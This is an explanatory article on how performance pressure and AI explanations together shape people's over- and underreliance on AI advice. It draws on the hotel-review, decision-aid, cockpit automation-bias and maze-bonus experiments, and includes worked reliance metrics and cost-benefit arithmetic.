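# How performance pressure and explanations together affect reliance on AI advice

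## What pressure, explanation and appropriate reliance mean in these experiments

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. The person can err by accepting wrong advice (overreliance) or rejecting correct advice (underreliance). Designers often show an explanation with the advice, hoping it will help people tell good advice from bad. People make many of these decisions under performance pressure, which is any condition that makes doing well more important to them or more difficult. Researchers have seldom varied explanations and pressure in the same experiment.

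*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) uses hotel reviews, some from real guests and some made up by paid writers. A participant might read a short review and mark it as genuine. The screen then shows the AI's answer, "deceptive", and colours the words in the review that contributed to that prediction. The participant can keep the first answer or switch. A correct final answer earns 50 cents and a wrong one loses 80 cents. People who judge these reviews alone are right about 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

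Does the threat of losing 80 cents change how the coloured words affect this person's reliance on the AI, and vice versa?

### Four patterns an experiment could find

Statisticians call this dependence an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor differs between levels of another. Suppose an experimenter tests all four combinations of pressure (low or high) and explanation (present or absent), and records how often people respond to the advice appropriately, accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. All percentages in the next four tables are invented.

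Explanations might help by the same amount whatever the pressure. Both factors then matter, but they do not interact:

| No interaction | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60% | 50% |
| With explanation | 70% | 60% |

Explanations might help more under pressure, perhaps because people with money at stake bother to read them. In this version the gain is 5 points at low pressure and 15 at high:

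| Help more under pressure | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60% | 50% |
| With explanation | 65% | 65% |

They might help less, for instance because a running clock leaves no time to read them. The gain shrinks from 15 points to 5:

| Help less under pressure | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60% | 50% |
| With explanation | 75% | 55% |

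Or the effect might reverse. Hurried people could treat the mere presence of an explanation as a reason to accept the advice, so that a gain of 10 points becomes a loss of 10:

| Reversal | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60% | 50% |
| With explanation | 70% | 40% |

The two questions about the 80 cents and the coloured words turn out to have a single numerical answer. Write E and N for the scores with and without an explanation, and add "high" or "low" for the pressure. Then

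(E high − N high) − (E low − N low) = (E high − E low) − (N high − N low).

The left side is how much pressure changes the effect of explanations, and the right side is how much explanations change the effect of pressure. In the invented figures above, explanations help more under pressure, and both sides equal 10 points (15 − 5 on the left and 0 − (−10) on the right). In a real sample, a statistical test is needed to judge whether a difference of that size exceeds chance.

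Testing explanations only at low pressure gives an experimenter only the left-hand column. A rise in the score from 60% to 70% in that column is consistent with both the no-interaction table and the reversal table.

### Answer, advice, final answer

For the hotel-review task, Haduong and Smith used the judge-advisor system, a procedure that Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995 for research on advice-taking. Each participant (the judge) answered alone, saw the answer from the AI (the advisor), and then gave a final answer. Participants rated their confidence on a seven-point scale both times. After two practice reviews, they got no feedback on whether they had been right, so that the results would not change their trust in the AI during the task.

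If the AI's answer and a person's final answer are both "deceptive", researchers can't tell whether the advice changed the person's mind or matched what they already thought, unless the person also answered before seeing it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) considered the lack of a first answer a serious defect in older measures, partly on ethical grounds, because a physician who abandons a correct diagnosis on an AI's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed it anyway.

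Other experimenters show the advice together with the task and collect one answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this order "AI-first" and the order with a provisional answer "human-first". Human-first has become the norm in this research. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 collected a first answer and 4 showed the advice with the task (some did both).

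Whether people answer before or after seeing the advice affects their behaviour as well as measurement. People tend to give extra weight to early information, a bias known as anchoring. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment on clinical imaging, people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had already made their own assessment. But according to research summarised in *From Evidence to Decision*, experts who answer first use the advice less even when the AI is more accurate, while people who see the advice first decide faster and feel more confident.

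Requiring a first answer complicates any study of pressure because it gets people thinking before the advice arrives, which is also roughly what a large bonus is supposed to do. An experiment with two answers may therefore leave less room for higher stakes to improve decisions than a setting that shows the AI's answer from the start. Reconsidering a finished judgement also takes effort, which is hard to spare under time pressure.

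### Counting good and bad reliance

With a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer, each either right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis set them out under several rival definitions, of which two matter most:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Judged without the first answer | Judged with the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Success, counts towards RAIR |
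| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Failure, counts towards RAIR |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Success, counts towards RSR |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Failure, counts towards RSR |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

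RAIR and RSR are the measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced along with an experiment of their own. RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance:

RAIR = (cases with first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) ÷ (all cases with first answer wrong and advice right)

RSR = (cases with first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) ÷ (all cases with first answer right and advice wrong)

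The denominator of each fraction is the number of eligible cases. Schemmer and colleagues exclude every decision where the AI agreed with the person's first answer, because an observer can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

For example, a person might judge 20 reviews with advice from an AI that is right on 10 and wrong on 10. Where the advice is right, the person's first answer is wrong on 5 reviews, and they switch to the AI's answer on 3 of those, so RAIR is 3/5 = 0.60. Where the advice is wrong, their first answer is right on 6 reviews, and they keep it on 4 of those, so RSR is 4/6 = 0.67. The other 9 decisions count toward neither measure.

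If the person never abandons an answer that the AI confirms, 12 of the 20 final answers are right, up from 11 before the advice. The older way of counting makes the person look worse, because they accepted 6 of the AI's 10 wrong answers. But in 4 of those 6 reviews, they had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

If the same person switches to the AI's answer in two more cases, one where the advice is right and one where it is wrong, RAIR rises to 4/5 = 0.80 and RSR falls to 3/6 = 0.50, but the number of right final answers is still 12. Somebody who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and is as accurate as the AI. A person who follows the AI in a fraction *a* of disagreements, regardless of whether it is right, will have a RAIR of about *a* and an RSR of about 1 − *a*. A rise in RAIR under pressure is therefore hard to interpret without RSR, because it could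 come from better judgement or from plain compliance.

A perfect score of 1 on both is mostly a theoretical limit. As Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge, people cannot pick out the AI's errors if they follow no recognisable pattern. They also use a separate criterion for whether a person's reliance is appropriate overall, which is that the person with the AI must be more accurate than either would be alone. The person in the example narrowly meets it, with 12 right answers compared with 11 alone and 10 for the AI.

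Numerical estimates need a different measure, because a person can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice. If someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, is told 600, and settles on 460, the weight is 60/200 = 0.30. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. Averaging two independent, well-meant estimates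 usually improves accuracy, so a weight near 0.5 is often sensible, but most people give advice less weight than that.

An average weight of 0.30 might mean that everyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that three people in ten copied it and the rest ignored it. The average also doesn't measure whether the advice was good enough to justify that weight. RAIR and RSR are more informative for right-or-wrong tasks such as the hotel reviews.

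### Stakes, time limits and an audience

"Pressure" covers at least three things that an experimenter can change, and there is no good reason to expect them to act alike.

Stakes are what a person gains from a right answer or loses from a wrong one. Higher stakes make effort more valuable. In Haduong and Smith's baseline condition, a right answer earned 50 cents and a wrong one cost nothing, so correcting a wrong answer was worth 50 cents. With an 80-cent penalty for wrong answers, the same correction was worth $1.30. According to Raees and Papangelis's summary of research on mental effort, people weigh the benefit of thinking against the effort it takes. If so, they should check the AI's answer more carefully when the stakes are higher.

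A time limit reduces how much effort people can make. Haduong and Smith's timed condition paid the same 50 cents, but only for a right answer within 30 seconds. Even someone who badly wants the money has only those 30 seconds to compare the coloured words with the review.

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else. It may make people think harder, but it may also push them towards whatever is easiest to defend. An on-screen explanation gives them a ready-made justification, whether or not it is sound.

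*Choking Under Pressure* (DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) gives a reason not to treat different kinds of pressure as the same. In its experiment, 130 students learned to sort figures into categories. One group could earn $10 by improving their score by 20%, and were told that a partner's bonus also depended on them (the partner did not exist). Another group was filmed, supposedly for students and professors to watch. A control group had neither the incentive nor the camera. On a seven-point scale, the money group rated the pressure at 4.95 and the filmed group at 5.15, too close to tell apart, while the control group rated it at 4.29.

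Yet the two pressures harmed different kinds of learning. Money slowed the learning of categories that follow a rule people can put into words, but not of categories they learn by feel from several features at once. Being filmed slowed the learning of the second kind but not the first. Averaged over both tasks, pressure had no detectable effect, so the overall average would have hidden this interaction. Nobody in the experiment received advice, and being filmed is related to having to justify oneself but is not the same, so the result does not carry over directly to AI advice. It does show that two pressures that feel equally strong can have different effects.

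These results belong to an older line of research on choking. Baumeister (1984), in a paper also called *Choking Under Pressure*, used the word for a drop in performance when circumstances make doing well more important. In three of his six experiments, performance fell when people paid more attention to how they were doing the task. In the other three, it fell under implicit competition, a cash incentive or an audience. Baumeister concluded that pressure makes people watch themselves, which disrupts normally automatic skills. Ariely and colleagues (2009), in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, raise the same mechanism as one way bigger incentives can lower performance. The main rival account is that worry about the outcome distracts people by using up attention the task needs.

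Distraction seems the more likely way for pressure to hurt performance when people judge hotel reviews, since few have practised the task until it became automatic, as a golf swing can. DeCaro and colleagues reserve "choking" for performance below what a person's skill would predict, so people who do worse against a clock may not have choked in that sense and may just have had less time to read.

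### Explanations, and whether anyone can check them

An explanation, in these experiments, is anything displayed with the advice to show why the AI gave it. Advice without one is prediction-only advice.

The coloured words in the hotel reviews are feature highlighting, produced with a method called LIME. LIME takes one review, makes many copies with some of the words deleted, and records how the model's prediction changes from copy to copy. It then fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight based on those changes. Words with large weights get one colour for "genuine" and another for "deceptive". The highlighting is an estimate of which words most affected the model's prediction for that review. It may not make sense to a reader. In one of Haduong and Smith's examples, the word "is" appears as a sign of a genuine review.

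A generated text explanation is a short justification that a language model writes for a given answer. Haduong and Smith gave ChatGPT a review and a label, "genuine" or "deceptive", and asked it to explain the label in under 50 words. ChatGPT could write a fluent reason for either label on the same review. An explanation may therefore not reflect how the advice was produced, and having one is not evidence that the advice is right.

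Other experimenters show similar past cases with known answers, or draw the proposed solution itself, such as a path through a maze.

For a person who has to decide, these types differ most in whether the explanation can be checked against the task. A person can check a path through a maze by tracing it, and if it runs through a wall, the advice is wrong, however the AI arrived at it. Highlighted words in a review cannot be checked this way. The reader can see that "luxurious" is highlighted but cannot tell from that whether the writer ever stayed at the hotel. Generated text can be only partly checked. If it gives the lack of any complaint as the reason for calling a review deceptive, the reader can confirm that the review contains no complaint, but many honest guests have no complaints either.

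*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues more generally that, for a single isolated decision, it matters more that an explanation is verifiable than that it is faithful. An explanation is verifiable if it lets a person establish whether the answer is right, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached that answer. Faithful explanations may still help people learn over time what an AI is good at. But a person could use the maze path to check the answer even if the path were unfaithful, and could be unable to check an answer using LIME's colours even if they were perfectly faithful.

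Checking also takes time, so an explanation's value can depend on the type of pressure. A 30-second limit leaves room for a five-second check but not a two-minute one, so it could make a quick-to-check explanation more valuable and a slow one useless. Higher stakes give people a reason to do the slow check, but they help little if the explanation offers nothing to check. A person who studies the coloured words twice as long for 80 cents may learn nothing more about the review.

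## Earlier experiments on pay and justification with decision aids

Researchers in psychology, accounting and aviation studied how people use decision aids under pressure long before AI advice came with explanations. In their work, a decision aid is a formula, rule or automatic alert that proposes an answer and leaves the decision to a person. The experiments below show how pay and accountability change people's willingness to follow advice, but none of them varied explanations.

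### Paying people who already have a good rule

In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave participants the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which students had won honours. They also gave participants a simple formula for this, told them it was right 70% of the time, and warned them that it was hard to beat. Some participants earned nothing for accuracy, some earned 10 cents per right answer, and some competed for a prize for the best score among 16 people, worth about $7 in 1997 money.

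People who earned nothing mostly used the formula. Those with money at stake used it less and got fewer predictions right. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), a review of 74 studies, reports two sets of accuracy figures. In the text, accuracy falls from 66% without pay to 63% with 10 cents per answer. In the table, which marks its figures as the control group's, accuracy is 70% without pay, 64% with 10 cents and 66% with the prize. Over 20 students, participants offered 10 cents got about half an answer fewer right by the text's figures, and a little over one fewer by the table's. The effect is small either way, and the review reports no significance test for it.

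Some arithmetic shows why departing from a decent formula is usually a mistake. Suppose someone departs from it on a share *d* of the students, and a share *s* of those departures fall on students the formula gets wrong. There are only two possible answers, so every departure either corrects an error or creates one:

accuracy = 0.70 + *d* × (2*s* − 1)

Departing from the formula improves accuracy only if *s*, the share of departures that correct an error, is above one half. If a person can't tell the formula's errors from its successes, 30% of their departures will correct an error, so their accuracy will be 0.70 − 0.4*d*, where *d* is the share of cases in which they depart. On that assumption, 66% accuracy corresponds to departing on two students out of 20, and 63% to three or four.

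Pay may have led people to use the formula less because following it means accepting about six mistakes in 20, which may be hard for someone who badly wants each answer to be right. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, recount a related suggestion from the 1986 paper that people tend to switch strategy when feedback shows they got a case wrong. Because even the best strategy sometimes fails, they may not realise that they have just abandoned it. Camerer and Hogarth interpret the effect of pay as misdirected effort, though nobody measured effort directly. The effect isn't choking, because people chose to apply the formula less often rather than getting worse at applying it.

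Pay doesn't always have this effect. Camerer and Hogarth also list a 1964 experiment by Siegel, Siegel and Andrews in which people bet repeatedly on chance events. The best policy is to bet on the more likely event every time and accept the losses. People chose that event 70% of the time without pay, 77% with pay and 93% at the highest stakes, so money made them more willing to accept some errors. One plausible reason for the difference is that chance events offer little to reason about, whereas people looking at a student's grades might think they could spot the exceptions by reading carefully.

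If that is the reason, explanations could make the problem worse. Coloured words on a hotel review give a motivated person more material for second-guessing the AI, whether or not the colours help them find its errors. The prediction for the honours experiment is therefore that when AI advice is better than a person's own judgement, higher stakes will increase underreliance and lower RAIR, and that an explanation nobody can check won't prevent this.

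Confidence probably matters too. In another experiment from the 1986 paper, which Sieck and Arkes describe, participants took a baseball quiz and then picked which of three candidates had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. They had each player's statistics and a rule to choose the player whose team finished highest. The rule was right about 75% of the time. People who did well on the quiz were more confident, but they used the rule less and picked fewer winners than people who did badly.

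That comparison is correlational. Sieck and Arkes tested the role of confidence directly, using an equation that correctly classified 77% of prospective jurors as for or against physician-assisted suicide. Participants seldom looked at the equation's answers and did worse than the equation. Ordinary feedback on right and wrong answers did not reduce their overconfidence. Enhanced feedback comparing their confidence with their accuracy did, and those participants then relied more on the equation and judged better. An explanation that makes people feel they understand the case might have the opposite effect, but these experiments did not test that.

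### A prize for rating bonds, with and without an aid

The honours experiment shows how pay affects people who have a decision aid. Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, compared people with and without an aid, which makes it possible to test whether the aid changes the effect of pay. Participants sorted company bonds into four rating categories using three numerical measures of each company's finances. Some also received a decision aid, a score for the bond's rating. The pressure was a prize of about $121 in 1997 money for each of the two best performers out of 51.

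Camerer and Hogarth report the average number of correct ratings, with the variance of the scores, which I give here in brackets:

| | No prize | Prize | Effect of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 4.64 (3.57) | 5.58 (1.74) | +0.94 |
| With aid | 6.38 (1.85) | 6.04 (3.35) | −0.34 |
| Effect of the aid | +1.74 | +0.46 | |

The prize increased correct ratings by 0.94 among people who had no aid and slightly reduced them, by 0.34, among people who had one, an interaction of −1.28. The aid still improved ratings under pressure, but by about three quarters less than it did without the prize.

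Camerer and Hogarth give no significance tests, but the variances allow a rough check. If each of the four groups had 51 members, the interaction of 1.28 is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the 51 competitors were instead split evenly between the two prize groups, and the other two groups were the same size as these, it is about 2.0. The drop of 0.34 among people with the aid is only about one standard error on either assumption. So there is fair evidence that the aid removed the benefit of the prize, and much weaker evidence that the prize did harm.

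The prize also gave people a reason to depart from the aid. If everyone follows the same aid, everyone gets the same score, so a person who wants to finish in the top two of 51 has to depart from it somewhere and hope to be lucky. That gamble is sensible for winning the prize even if it lowers the expected number of correct ratings. It also fits the variances, which rose with the prize among people who had the aid and fell among people who didn't. Camerer and Hogarth note that tournaments should in theory encourage this kind of risk-taking, but that few researchers have studied it carefully.

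This can't be the full explanation, because the students' honours experiment included a plain payment of 10 cents per right answer, and accuracy still fell even though nobody gains from gambling under that scheme. The payment per answer is also closer to the 50 cents in the hotel-review experiment, so the honours result is the better guide to how stakes might matter there.

Ashton also tested two other pressures, feedback and written justification. Without the aid, feedback raised the average from 4.64 to 5.55, and having to justify ratings in writing raised it to 5.31. Camerer and Hogarth give figures for people with the aid only for the prize, so we can't assume that justification interacts with an aid in the same way as a tournament.

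Ashton's result suggests that a benefit of explained AI advice measured without pressure may shrink once people compete for money. But the result concerns the benefit of having an aid, not of having it explained. An experiment on explanations would give everyone the advice and vary only the explanation, and people might respond differently to an explanation than to the aid itself.

Both results also need replication. Camerer and Hogarth found that pay most often had no effect on average performance. They expected many of the studies in which pay did harm to prove controversial, and suggested that researchers interested in incentives start by trying to replicate those studies.

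### Answering for one's accuracy in a simulated cockpit

In the honours and bond experiments, people had trouble sticking with useful advice. Researchers in aviation worried more about people following automation too readily, which they call automation bias. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation didn't flag it. It can also lead to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the automation without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

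In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students in a simulated flight task. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and they had to press the right button when an event occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and other instruments were always right.

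Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. Yet the aid improved performance overall. Students with it averaged 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

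They made these errors even though they underrated the aid, putting the accuracy of its instructions at about 82% when it was 94%. A dependable check was on the screen the whole time, but knowing that the aid could be wrong wasn't enough to make them use the check consistently. The steering task also took up much of their attention. A designer who adds a checkable explanation to AI advice can't assume that busy people will check it.

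Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. They attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to ignoring other information and partly to a belief that the automation had better judgement. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that there is little research on accountability when people work with machines.

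The results for professional pilots were less clear. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this finding came from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Professional pilots may also feel accountable for a flight whatever an experimenter tells them, in which case the instruction may have added little.

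What people are accountable for seems likely to matter, because accountability for accuracy gives them a reason to check the gauges, while accountability for speed would discourage checking. *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid* (2001), an accounting experiment, included a condition in which people had to justify a judgement only when they disagreed with the aid. This rule makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, so it could encourage overreliance even though it is a form of accountability.

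The cockpit experiments suggest that holding people accountable for accuracy will reduce overreliance on explained AI advice if they can use the explanation to check the advice, as the students could use the gauges. The experiments give no reason to expect this effect when the explanation is of little help in checking the advice.

### How often people depart from advice, and when

In the honours experiment, pay made people depart from a formula more often, and their accuracy fell. Accountability made students in the flight task depart from an alert more often, but they made fewer errors. The equation for the honours task helps to reconcile these results. Pressure may mainly change *d*, how often people depart from the advice. Whether that helps depends on *s*, the share of departures made when the advice is wrong. Reliable gauges can raise *s* close to 1, but nothing in the honours task identified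 the formula's mistakes.

An explanation could matter by changing *s*. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and pressure raises the share of departures from 10% to 30%. Suppose also that 30% of departures fall on the AI's errors without an explanation and 70% with one. The equation then gives these invented results:

| | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
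| Prediction only | 66% | 58% |
| With a useful explanation | 74% | 82% |

Pressure causes a loss of 8 points without the explanation and a gain of 8 with it, an interaction of 16 points. If the explanation leaves *s* at 30% and doesn't change how often people depart, both rows are identical and there is no interaction. With real people, pressure could also change *s*, by making them check more carefully or by leaving no time to check, and an explanation could change *d* by making the advice more persuasive.

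No experiment described here can test this account, because none compared the same advice with and without an explanation. The aids also differed from much AI advice. Participants in the honours and flight tasks knew from the start that their aid could err, and the honours group knew how often. The baseball rule was so simple that it was a perfectly faithful explanation of its own advice, yet the people who knew most about baseball were the least willing to use it.

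## A maze task with bonuses and highlighted paths

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. The studies compared the same advice with and without an explanation, and the fourth also varied the payment for a right answer. In that study, the payment and the explanation each reduced overreliance, but the published results do not show whether either changed the effect of the other.

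### The mazes and the advice

Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, and participants had to find the true one. Easy mazes measured 10 × 10 squares, medium ones 25 × 25 and hard ones 50 × 50. Six online workers first tried the mazes without help. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard maze only if at least one worker failed.

The maze has four exits, which makes it easier to tell reliance from guessing. When the AI is wrong, a person who ignores it and guesses will still match its answer 25% of the time, compared with 50% in a task with two answers, such as the hotel reviews.

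The researchers scripted the advice and explanations instead of using an AI model. They made 80% of the advice correct, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. A highlighted path drew the AI's route on the maze, while a written path listed the steps beside it ("left, up, right, up" and so on). Whenever the advice was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these explanations exposed errors more reliably than most real ones do.

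Participants practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. They got no feedback in the main round. The researchers never told them how accurate the AI was, though some of the practice advice was wrong. Participants saw the advice together with the maze and gave only one answer, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. The researchers instead measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepted.

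### Hard mazes and readable explanations

In Study 1, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's chosen exit and half also saw the highlighted path. Within each half, some people did easy and medium mazes and others did hard ones. Nobody earned a bonus for accuracy. These are the estimated reductions in overreliance from adding the path:

| Maze | Reduction (log-odds) | 95% credible interval |
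|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the statistical model. Only the interval for hard mazes excludes zero.

The published table gives no units. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper on the same study, describes a parallel analysis in log-odds, and the 2023 figures are consistent with that scale. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which here are the chance of accepting wrong advice divided by the chance of rejecting it. On that scale, a reduction of 1.74 divides the odds by about 5.7. For a typical person on a typical hard maze, the workshop paper's coefficients convert to overreliance of about 67% without the path and 27% with it.

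We can be less sure that the path helped *more* in hard mazes than in medium ones. By a rough calculation from the intervals, the two effects differ by about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The contrast with easy mazes is more certain if we measure it in percentage points. By the workshop paper's coefficients, people without an explanation accepted wrong advice on easy mazes only about 0.3% of the time, so the path could barely lower that rate.

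For Study 2, the researchers recruited 170 more people and gave them the written path. These participants accepted more wrong advice than people with the highlighted path, by 1.63 log-odds in both medium and hard mazes. An exploratory analysis found no difference between the written path and no explanation. The two paths held the same information, so the highlighted path seems to have helped because it was easier to use. The result also counts against the idea that any explanation makes people trust an AI more, since the written path should then have increased overreliance compared with no explanation.

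Study 3 made the errors even more obvious in hard mazes. In one version the highlighted line stopped when it hit a wall, and in another it continued beyond the wall in blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted any wrong advice, but the group was small and the study was exploratory. The blue line also made the error very easy to see. If a real system could detect its own illegal moves, there would be no reason for it to recommend an exit that required one.

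### One cent or fifty cents

Study 4 combined the bonus and the highlighted path. All 114 participants did hard mazes. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw the path. Everyone did one block of mazes for 1 cent per right answer and another for 50 cents, in random order.

The earlier procedure for hard mazes had 15 mazes, with wrong advice on three. The researchers added a sixteenth, also with wrong advice, to make the two blocks equal. The AI is therefore wrong on four mazes, about two per block, which lowers its accuracy to 75%. A perfect score would earn 8 cents in the low-bonus block and $4 in the high-bonus block, the same amount participants in the earlier studies got for the whole session.

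| Change | Reduction in overreliance (log-odds) | 95% credible interval | Odds divided by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents instead of 1 cent | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 | 2.5 |
| Highlighted path instead of prediction only | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 | 12 |

Both intervals exclude zero. A reduction of 0.93 would take overreliance from 67% to 44%, or from 27% to 13%, depending on the starting rate. The path had the larger effect even though the high bonus was fifty times the low one.

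Vasconcelos and colleagues did not estimate how pressure and explanations work together. The appendix shows that they fitted two separate models. One compared the bonuses and left out the explanation, and the other compared the explanations and left out the bonus, so neither could estimate an interaction. Neither of the study's two hypotheses was about an interaction, and the results table doesn't include one. The experiment did produce data for all four combinations, so a third model could estimate the interaction, but with two wrong answers per person per block, the estimate would be imprecise.

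The highlighted path reduced overreliance by 2.47 log-odds here and by 1.74 in Study 1, where nobody earned a bonus. This is weak evidence that explanations help more when money is at stake, because the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors and the two studies also differed in other ways.

Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their preregistration, the plan researchers file before collecting data, did not specify the division into blocks. They wanted each person to experience both bonuses because people judge gains against a reference point. That is reasonable, but it means the study measured how people respond to a change in pay. Switching from one bonus to the other may make 50 cents look generous or 1 cent look hardly worth the trouble. The effect could be smaller among people who are only offered one rate.

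Habits could also carry over between blocks. Someone who gets used to tracing the path for 50 cents may keep doing it for 1 cent. The bonus would then appear to matter less among people shown the path than if each person had received only one rate. Random order balances the blocks on average but does not remove this problem.

The study also reports only what people did with wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the bonus improved decisions overall. The bonus might have made people reject more right advice too, just as pay made people in the honours experiment depart from a good formula too often. The AI was right on three mazes for every one it got wrong, so a rise of 7 percentage points in underreliance would cancel a fall of about 20 points in overreliance. This is less of a concern for people who saw the highlighted path, because they could confirm a right answer as easily as spot a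 wrong one.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results with a cost-benefit account. People can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, or they can engage with the task by solving it themselves or checking the advice. They choose whichever seems to offer the better balance of benefits and costs, not necessarily consciously. The paper puts this in words, but a simple inequality captures the main idea. A person checks the advice if

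stake × accuracy gain > cost of checking.

The stake is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one. The accuracy gain is how much checking raises the chance of a right answer, compared with accepting the advice. The cost of checking is the time and effort it takes, expressed in cents.

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a check catches every error, checking raises accuracy by 0.2, from 0.8 to 1. Checking is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 cents at the low bonus of 1 cent and 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents at the high bonus of 50 cents. Whether people check depends on how those amounts compare with the effort of checking, valued in cents. The effort values in the two cases below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

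In the first case, checking costs 2 cents with the highlighted path and 15 cents without it:

| | 1 cent at stake | 50 cents at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only (cost 15) | Accept | Accept |
| With path (cost 2) | Accept | Check |

Without the highlighted path, solving a hard maze takes more effort than even a 50-cent bonus justifies. When the path is shown as an explanation, checking the AI's answer is worth the effort for 50 cents but not for 1 cent. Raising the bonus therefore changes behaviour only when people see the explanation.

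In the second case, checking costs 0.1 cents with the path and 5 cents without it:

| | 1 cent at stake | 50 cents at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only (cost 5) | Accept | Check |
| With path (cost 0.1) | Check | Check |

With the highlighted path as an explanation, checking the AI's advice is so easy that people do it for a 1-cent bonus, and a bigger bonus doesn't change their behaviour. Without the explanation, they need the bigger bonus to make the effort worthwhile.

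The same theory allows opposite interactions. The bonus matters when the cost of checking is between 0.2 and 10 cents. An explanation can lower the cost into that range, as in the first case, or below it, as in the second. The bonus would have the same effect with and without the path if both costs were inside the range, such as 2 and 5 cents, and no effect if both were outside it, such as 0.1 and 15 cents.

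In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos described easier explanations and higher stakes as two ways of getting people to engage with an explanation. A designer needs only one of them if either is enough on its own. But if neither works without the other, someone who tested the explanation only at low stakes would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

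People in real groups have different costs, so we should expect some to accept and others to check. Both with and without the path, the effect of the bonus is the share of people whose cost in that condition falls between 0.2 and 10 cents. The interaction is the difference between those two shares.

Here are two invented sets of overreliance rates, one for each case:

| | 1 cent | 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
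| Bonus matters only with path: prediction only | 65% | 65% |
| Bonus matters only with path: highlighted path | 35% | 15% |
| Bonus matters only without path: prediction only | 75% | 55% |
| Bonus matters only without path: highlighted path | 25% | 25% |

In both sets, overreliance averages 50% at the low bonus and 40% at the high one, and 65% without the highlighted path and 25% with it. An analysis of each factor separately, like the one for Study 4, would find the same effects in both sets, so the published results are compatible with either.

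### What the inequality leaves out

Participants probably cared about more than money. Money alone should not have led anyone in Study 1 to check the advice, yet people with the highlighted path rejected most of the wrong advice in hard mazes. Some participants enjoyed the puzzles, and others may have wanted to do well.

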